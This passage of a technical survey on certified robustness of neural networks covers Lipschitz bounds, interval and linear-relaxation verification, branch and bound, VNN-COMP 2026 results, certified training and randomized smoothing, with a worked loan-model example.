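Checking all four on/off patterns gave the loan model's exact constant, but a network with 1,000 hidden units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the exact ℓ2 constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) computes exact ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants for small networks, using an integer-programming solver to handle the on/off choices. It also proves that, under a standard assumption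 in complexity theory, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation for every network.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends these results. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer under every ℓp norm, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞. With two hidden layers, approximating it within any factor is also NP-hard, because such an approximation would reveal whether the constant is zero. These results concern the worst case over all networks, so efficient methods may still work well on particular networks, especially those designed to make the bound easy to compute.

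### Why the CLEVER score is not a bound

Sampling avoids most of this computation. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their method draws batches of random points around an input, computes the slope of the score gap at each point, and keeps the largest slope from each batch. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the distribution of the maxima of large samples approaches one of three families if it converges at all. CLEVER fits a family with a finite upper end point to the largest slopes and uses the fitted end point as the local constant. The CLEVER score is the gap at the input divided by this constant.

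CLEVER runs on large image networks, and on several of them its estimates agreed with the sizes of the changes that strong attacks needed. It can therefore help compare models, but it can't certify that a model is robust, because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" (Goodfellow, 2018, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*). The sampled slopes prove only that the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the largest of them, and CLEVER extrapolates from them to estimate its actual value.

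If the lender rounds income and debt to the nearest 0.01 before scoring, the score is flat at almost every point, with jumps between the flat parts. Every sampled slope is then zero, so the estimated constant is zero and the estimated radius is infinite, even though the lender still declines the applicant at (0.75, 0.45). Goodfellow showed that gradient masking, in which a model's slopes don't reflect its real sensitivity, causes this kind of overestimate.

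Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, proposed replacing preprocessing steps that have no useful slope with a smooth function when computing slopes. They demonstrated this on a 121-layer image network. The method helps when the tester knows which step causes the masking, but the result is still an estimate.

### Building networks with a known constant

A better bound helps little if the network's output really does change sharply with small changes to the input. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. A large margin isn't evidence of robustness unless L is known, because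 doubling the weights of the last layer doubles both the margin and L and leaves the radius unchanged.

Most designs give every layer a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. They use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the ℓ2 length of every vector, as the loan model's first layer does apart from its scaling. A ReLU activation function sets negative values to 0 and so loses part of the signal, which a network limited to L = 1 can't make up by using larger weights elsewhere. Many designs instead sort the hidden values in pairs, which preserves the vector's length. Brau and colleagues report a proof that networks which sort hidden values in groups can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but the proof applies to ℓ∞ and doesn't carry over directly to ℓ2.

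Training must also keep the matrices orthogonal. One way is to add a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only if the matrix W is orthogonal. Because training balances this penalty against accuracy, the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so a certificate is sound only if it uses an upper bound on each layer's actual norm.

Parameterised layers remove this competition. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ) converts it into an orthogonal matrix. In the 2 by 2 case, θ − θᵀ has one free number a, and exp(θ − θᵀ) is a rotation by the angle a. Setting a to 45 degrees gives the loan model's first layer without the scaling. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter over an image, are harder to constrain because the whole operation has to preserve length. Many methods apply the formula after a Fourier transform, which splits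 the convolution into separate small matrices but requires extra transforms at every layer.

A third approach trains W directly and keeps it on the *orthogonal manifold*, the curved surface formed by all orthogonal matrices. Each update removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface and moves W along the surface. For a 2 by 2 rotation matrix, each update changes only the angle.

Even with a known Lipschitz constant such as L = 1, a network with tiny margins has tiny certificates, so training uses losses that enlarge the margin. A common one subtracts √2·L·ε from the true class's score before computing the usual loss, which trains the network to reach the margin that a certificate at radius ε requires. The abstaining networks of Leino and colleagues add the same quantity to the second-highest class score and use the result as the score of a "no reliable answer" class. This class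 therefore has the highest score exactly when the input has no certificate at ε.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters, when most earlier systems had at most 32 million. It trains orthogonal matrices on their manifold, where the matrix exponential takes the most computation in each update. Large networks train in small steps, so the method approximates the exponential of a step A with the first few terms of I + A + A²/2 + …, which are accurate enough when A is small. The small errors accumulate, so once per pass through the data, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

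To combine information from neighbouring pixels, LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels, the separate feature maps inside the network, by one position up, down, left or right. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after each shift. A theorem motivates the use of shifts. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves ℓ2 distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Without any shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gives 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

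The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged, so it never increases the distance between two inputs. The final pooling step, which takes the ℓ2 length of each channel, also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Hu and colleagues report these percentages on CIFAR-10. "Clean" is ordinary accuracy, and the last three columns give certified robust accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

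| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRO, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
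| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

AOL and SLL, two older designs with parameterised layers, do better than LipNeXt at the largest radius when none of them trains on images from a generative model. Their clean accuracy is much lower, but their accuracy falls less as the radius grows. The larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding such images to the training set reverses that loss. However, the benefit of more data is limited. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

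Critics of these methods used to point mainly to their results on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two radii, so each network has its own clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
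| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of the images correctly and certifies 41.2% at radius 36/255. This certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than BRONet's with generated images, although LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters. The gain is much larger at radius 1, where certified accuracy rises from 14.2% to 22.4%.

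These radii are small. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 can alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, but only if the rest of the image stays the same. On CIFAR-10, this radius covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to about two-thirds of one level. But the guarantee is deterministic and requires no search or sampling.

Lipschitz certificates are fast enough to use on networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image, as Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) do for street scenes in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. Each pixel has its own certified radius rᵢ, and an ℓ2 attack of size ε can flip a set of pixels only if their values of rᵢ² add up to at most ε². Adding these values from the least robust pixel upward, and stopping before the total exceeds ε², therefore gives an upper limit on how many pixels can flip. With three pixels of radius 0.1,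 0.1 and 0.2, an attack of size 0.15 can flip at most two. Certifying an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes less than a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over random noise and is itself a way to enforce a Lipschitz bound.

### Attention and text

Language models and many image models use attention, in which each element of a sequence takes a weighted average of the others. In the standard version, the weights depend on products between elements, so no finite Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs.

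A sequence of three numbers, t, s and −s, is enough to show this. The output for the first element is a weighted average of all three, with weights proportional to exp(t·t), exp(t·s) and exp(−t·s). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in t shifts weight from −s to s, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1 and 67 for s = 10, and it grows without limit as s increases.

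If the inputs are bounded, a finite local constant exists, but the known bounds on it increase with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Layer normalisation, another standard part of these models, has no global constant either, because it divides by a standard deviation that can be arbitrarily close to zero.

To avoid this problem, researchers have changed attention. One version that Luo and colleagues describe computes its weights from squared distances instead of products. Its ℓ2 bound no longer depends on the size of the inputs but still grows roughly as √n·log n, where n is the number of elements. Transformers are networks built around attention, and Brau and colleagues know of none with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but replaces attention with shifts.

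The certificate requires a distance between inputs, but ℓp norms can't compare sentences of different lengths. For text, the Levenshtein distance can be used instead, which counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so the argument for the certificate still works. LipsLev, a 2024 method that both surveys cover, applies this to convolutional text classifiers. It extends the distance to the sequences of vectors inside the network, bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant in that distance, and divides the layer's output by this bound.

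The certified radius is then a number of edits, which can be computed from one run of the model. If each edit can change the margin between two classes by at most 1, a margin of 2.5 guarantees that two edits cannot change the label. Deleting "not" and the space after it takes only four character edits, so a certificate for four edits can prove that the classifier gives a sentence and its opposite the same label.

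## Bounding the output over a whole set of inputs

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change, but a certificate has to hold for only one perturbation set. Verification methods work on that set directly and look for the lowest margin that any input in it can have. Let m(x′) be the score at x′ of the class predicted at x, minus the highest rival score at x′. The prediction is stable over a perturbation set B if

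min m(x′) > 0, taken over all x′ in B.

Finding this minimum is hard because a neural network's margin can have many local minima. Any positive lower bound on the minimum is enough for a certificate, so most methods compute a bound instead of the exact value.

These methods need the network's weights, a bounded set of inputs and a valid bounding rule for every operation in the network. α,β-CROWN, the leading verification tool, takes a lower and an upper limit for each input and handles functions built from a list of supported operations, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Outsiders who can't see the weights can't calculate the bound themselves, so *Certified but Private* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a model's owner show that a bound is correct without revealing the data behind it.

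### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that needs the least computation, replaces each input and activation with a range. Each layer turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs. For a linear layer Wx + b, if the input ranges have midpoints c and half-widths r, the output ranges have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns a range from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

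This calculation failed earlier for the loan applicant at (0.8, 0.3) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The first hidden value, x₁ − x₂, has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.2, so it is at least 0.3. The second, x₁ + x₂ − 1, has midpoint 0.1 and half-width 0.2, so its ReLU output is at most 0.3. These ranges allow a score as low as −0.1.

The calculation takes only about as long as running the network twice (*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2019). It loses precision because the ranges don't capture how the hidden values depend on one another, so the bound can combine hidden values that no single applicant would produce.

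At radius ε, the interval bound for this applicant is 0.5 − 6ε, which is positive for radii below 0.083. The ℓ∞ product of layer norms gave the same radius. Unlike that product, the interval bound doesn't change when a hidden unit's weights are multiplied by 10 and its output weight is divided by 10. But its error tends to grow with every layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the bounds as quite weak for general networks.

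### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds the score with a linear function of the inputs, which preserves much of the dependence that intervals discard. Linear layers need no approximation. A ReLU needs none either if its input z is never negative or never positive over the perturbation set. If z can have either sign, so that l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

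The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u, and it never falls below the ReLU between those points because the ReLU is convex. The lower line passes through the origin. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) gives these lines as the relaxation in CROWN, a method that *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as tanh, using other pairs of lines.

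CROWN starts from the score and works back to the inputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces an undetermined ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU raises the score, and with its upper line if the ReLU reduces the score. In the loan model, the first ReLU is always on. The second has l = −0.1 and u = 0.3 and reduces the score, so the method uses the upper line, 0.3(z + 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75z + 0.075. This gives

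F ≥ 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.075 − 0.4 = 1.25x₁ − 2.75x₂ + 0.275.

A linear function is easy to minimise over a box. This one is lowest at the lowest income, 0.7, and the highest debt, 0.4, where it equals 0.875 − 1.1 + 0.275 = 0.05. The bound is positive, so the lender approves every applicant in the square.

The same step works for other norms. Over an ℓp ball of radius ε around x, the minimum of a·x′ + c is a·x + c − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the loan applicant, using the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum is 0.45 − 0.1·4 = 0.05, as before.

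The true minimum is 0.10, also at (0.7, 0.4). There the second hidden value is 0.1, but the upper line gives 0.15, which accounts for the entire error of 0.05. In a larger network, such errors add up over all undetermined ReLUs. Errors in early layers also widen the ranges l to u in later ones, which makes the later relaxations looser.

To find those ranges, CROWN repeats its backward calculation for each layer in turn. In a fully connected network with m layers of n units, this takes roughly m²n³ operations, compared with mn² for running the network once. This is still polynomial time, but far longer than propagating intervals takes.

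The choice of α doesn't affect the lower bound for the loan applicant, because that bound uses only the upper line of the one undetermined ReLU. It does affect the upper bound on the score, which a verifier would need to prove that an applicant is always declined. Over the same square, the upper bound is 1.0 − 0.1α, so it falls from 1.0 at α = 0 to the score's exact maximum of 0.9 at α = 1.

In a deep network, the best slope for one ReLU depends on the others. α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (2020), adjusts all the slopes, called α, by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. An attack uses a similar search to find a damaging input, and can miss one if the search is poor. In α-CROWN, stopping early can loosen the bound but never makes it wrong, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. When α-CROWN also adjusts the ranges of the hidden layers together with the final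 bound, it can beat a typical linear-programming verifier, as the α,β-CROWN team explains in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

### Exact search

To remove the remaining error, a method has to consider whether each undetermined ReLU is on or off. *Mixed-integer programming* does this with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. The output h of a ReLU with input z then satisfies

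h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, these conditions force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. For the loan applicant at radius 0.1, the lowest score is 0.10 with a = 1 and 0.40 with a = 0, so the exact minimum is 0.10. If a could also take fractional values, h could rise to the upper line of the relaxation, and the minimum would fall back to 0.05. This formulation requires every operation to be linear or piecewise linear, like the ReLU.

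With k undetermined ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns. Good solvers skip most of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because every counterexample produces an on/off pattern, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a given pattern allows a counterexample.

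The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 verification competition, shows why the problem is as hard as any in NP. It translates logic formulas into networks with one hidden layer. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true. One way to encode this clause is the unit max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Other units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network then has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast complete verifier would therefore make it possible to solve these formulas, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

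*Branch and bound* combines fast bounds with exact search. It first uses a relaxation to compute a bound for the whole problem. If the bound isn't positive, it picks an undetermined ReLU and splits the problem into one case where the ReLU is on and one where it is off. It then bounds each case and keeps splitting those that remain unproved. If every case has a positive bound, the original input has a certificate. If a case still fails when all its ReLUs are fixed and the bound is exact, the method has found a counterexample.

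At radius 0.12, linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.05 on the loan applicant's score, so it can't prove robustness. Splitting on the second ReLU gives two cases. The score is x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.6 when the ReLU is on and 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 when it is off. The lowest values of these expressions over the square are 0.02 and 0.12. Both are positive, so one split proves robustness at this radius.

The bound of 0.12 does not use the constraint z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0, which every applicant in the "off" case satisfies. β-CROWN uses this constraint without solving a separate linear program. For any β ≥ 0, adding βz can't raise the score in this case, so the minimum of the score plus βz over the whole square is still a valid lower bound. With β = 2, the bound rises from 0.12 to 0.32, the exact minimum for the "off" case. Gradient ascent can find good values of β and α together.

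This lets a graphics processor bound thousands of cases at once, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. α,β-CROWN tries α-CROWN first and starts splitting only if that fails. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that, in the original experiments, its verifier solved more than 90% of the test problems within 10 seconds each and was 100 to 1,000 times faster than verifiers that ran on ordinary processors.

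Splitting the inputs can also work, even with intervals alone. At radius 0.1, suppose the lender divides the income range into 0.7–0.75, 0.75–0.8 and 0.8–0.9. The interval bounds for the three pieces are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, which together prove what one interval calculation could not. This is practical when there are few inputs, but halving the range of every value in a small colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

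Most of the remaining work goes into choosing splits and avoiding unnecessary ones. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 96.6% to 99.9% of splits in α,β-CROWN did not lower the bound, depending on the network. Their method therefore makes several splits at once, skips the intermediate bounds, and searches back for the point where the bound first becomes positive. On 500 image problems, it reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

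The loan applicant shows how much each method gains.

| Method | Lower bound at radius 0.1 | Certifies radii below | Computation | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.10 | 0.083 | About two runs of the network | Ignores dependence between hidden values |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | 0.11 | A backward pass for each layer | Replaces undetermined ReLUs with lines |
| Exact search | 0.10 | 0.125 | Exponential in the worst case | None, apart from rounding |

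A certificate from any sound method is valid, so a user can combine methods. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues (2026) tried a fast linear method on images of handwritten digits, then used a slower semidefinite method only on those the first had failed to certify. The combination certified 36% of the images in 72 minutes. The slower method alone certified 22% in 156 minutes, partly because its solver failed to converge on some images. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust.

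### What current tools can verify

The annual VNN-COMP contest is the broadest comparison of verification tools. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants. Together they contained 467 networks and 3,373 instances. An instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, often 100 seconds or less. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

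Ladner and colleagues report these results for the first five tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
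| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Vibecheck was new. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, and it combines intervals, linear relaxation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound.

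SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into subproblems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The leading tools are therefore ahead mostly in proving robustness. The organisers note that the best performers again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, but almost a third of them came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without safeNLP, the share is 91%. The difficulty of the other benchmarks doesn't simply follow the size of the network.

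| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The VGGNet16 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel, and a small enough change leaves few ReLUs undetermined. The vision transformers are much harder to verify, although they have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters, only two or three layers, and a permitted change of just 1/255 per colour value. Attention multiplies and divides quantities that all vary with the input, so a verifier needs relaxations for those operations as well.

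Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which their attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark may not expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. From both this benchmark and the CIFAR-100 one, they had also removed images that a basic CROWN-like method could certify. The shares in the table therefore measure progress on selected problems, not certified robust accuracy.

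No tool proved any property on the traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks restrict most weights and activations to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples. The 2026 rules no longer allow any numerical tolerance on a counterexample's inputs. Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples, and the organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs that another program can check.

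### Training on a lower or an upper bound

A verifier can prove much more about a network trained to be easy to verify. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any input in the perturbation set can cause. Computing this loss exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods use an approximation.

For an applicant who would repay, the lender could use the loss log(1 + e^(−F)), which falls as the score F rises. At radius 0.1, the lowest score is 0.10 and the worst-case loss is 0.644. An attack that only cuts income reaches a score of 0.4 and a loss of 0.513, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Adversarial training* reduces a lower bound of this kind. The interval bound of −0.1 on the score gives a loss of 0.744, and linear relaxation gives 0.668. Both losses are upper bounds on the worst-case loss, and *certified training*, in its original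 form, reduces such an upper bound.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports results for two seven-layer networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with adversarial training and one with a form of certified training, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The adversarially trained network classified 88.2% of the images correctly and 73.3% under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The network with certified training classified 81.6% correctly and 70.7% under attack, and 64.4% of the same 500 images were certified. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but most of its robustness remains unproved.

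### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Networks trained with interval bounds have consistently done better than those trained with linear relaxations, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds, which are closer to the worst-case loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations.

The first is that tighter relaxations can make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. A common rule for CROWN, for instance, sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight can switch α between 0 and 1, which makes the bound jump. By contrast, the ends of an interval, max(0, l) and max(0, u), change continuously.

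The other explanation is that training can adapt a network to the method. Interval bounds are loose on an ordinary network, but Gowal and colleagues showed that suitable training makes them tight. Suppose the loan model's second unit were max(0, x₂ − 0.2), which depends on debt alone. Low income and high debt would then be the worst case for both units, and the interval bound would be exact. Training on interval bounds favours networks of this kind.

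This restricts what the network can learn, which helps explain its lower ordinary accuracy. Training can also be unstable at the start, so these methods usually begin with ordinary training and gradually increase the radius and the weight of the interval loss. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation* reports that results are sensitive to this schedule, which may need retuning for each dataset. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions. The advantage of intervals may therefore shrink if optimisation methods improve.

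### Combining attacks with interval bounds

The best current methods combine both kinds of training. MTL-IBP, one of the simplest, minimises

(1 − w)·(loss under attack) + w·(interval loss),

with a weight w between 0 and 1. A small w gives the network more freedom to fit the data, while a large w makes it easier to verify. SABR, another such method, computes intervals only over a smaller box around an input that an attack has found. These losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds on the worst case. The certificates remain sound, though, because a separate verifier proves them after training.

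Two 2026 methods add *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same design as the student. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the two networks' features, the values just before the final layer. It penalises the distance between the teacher's features on the original image and a range of student features, computed by combining an attack with interval bounds.

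Melis and colleagues instead compare class probabilities. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and adds the usual interval loss. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin, whereas ordinary adversarial training can always reduce its loss further by increasing the margin of a correct answer.

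The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified robust accuracy, in percent, for ℓ∞ changes. Most of the figures come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues. The retrained MTL-IBP networks are from the 2026 competition.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
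| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| MTL-IBP, retrained for the competition | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

Adding attacks to interval training helps a lot at the smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP gains 11 points of ordinary accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy over intervals alone. At 8/255, certified accuracy barely changes. SortNet, which has a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ∞, is well ahead of every ReLU network at that radius. Distillation mostly improves ordinary accuracy. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist's ordinary accuracy is almost 8 points above the original MTL-IBP result, but its certified accuracy is only 0.2 points higher.

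The results also depend heavily on tuning. The retrained MTL-IBP network does better than both distillation methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, without a teacher. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist themselves, with the same teacher and verifier as AD-CERT, it reached 59.8% certified accuracy in that setting, compared with 65.2% for AD-CERT. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow this gap, and the 64.6% in the table suggests that it would.

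On larger tasks, the loss of accuracy is still high. For ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist classifies 28.6% correctly, compared with about 40% for its teacher, and certifies 14.1% at radius 1/255.

Better training also produces networks that take longer to verify. To build a benchmark from the retrained networks, the competition's organisers included wider versions and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 ended without an answer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% of images unresolved, compared with 66.0% and 6.6% for the standard network. The wider network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%, so these results don't show which is more robust.

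## Bounding the prediction by averaging over random noise

Verification bounds get looser or slower to compute as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the model. It runs an existing classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The vote shares change slowly as the input moves, however erratic the original classifier is, so they are enough to compute a certified radius.

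Let f be the original, or base, classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose for x + η, where η adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every input value. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no ℓ2 change smaller than

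R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

alters the prediction of g. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ = 0.25 and pA is at least 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is at least 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.32.

If the lender smooths the loan model with σ = 0.1, the model approves about 94.1% of the noisy copies of the applicant at (0.8, 0.3), including copies with values outside the 0-to-1 scale. This gives a radius of 0.156, compared with a true distance of 0.158 for the original model.

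### Why the vote is stable

With two classes, one can prove the theorem by looking for the worst base classifier. Among all classifiers that choose class A for a share pA of the noisy copies of x, which one loses the most votes when x moves by δ? By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, it is a linear classifier. Its boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. After the move, its probability of choosing A is

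Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, a change of 0.1 can reduce the probability to 0.81, and a change of 0.32 can reduce it to 0.5.

The proof also shows that certifying a larger radius requires more information about the base classifier than pA alone, because the linear classifier has the same pA and its smoothed prediction changes just beyond R.

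The same radius follows from a Lipschitz bound. Let p(x) be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to a given class, and let h be 1 where f chooses that class and 0 elsewhere. The slope of p along a unit vector u is the average of h(x + σZ)·(u·Z), divided by σ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise. For a fixed p, this average is largest when h is 1 exactly where u·Z is largest, and it then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ.

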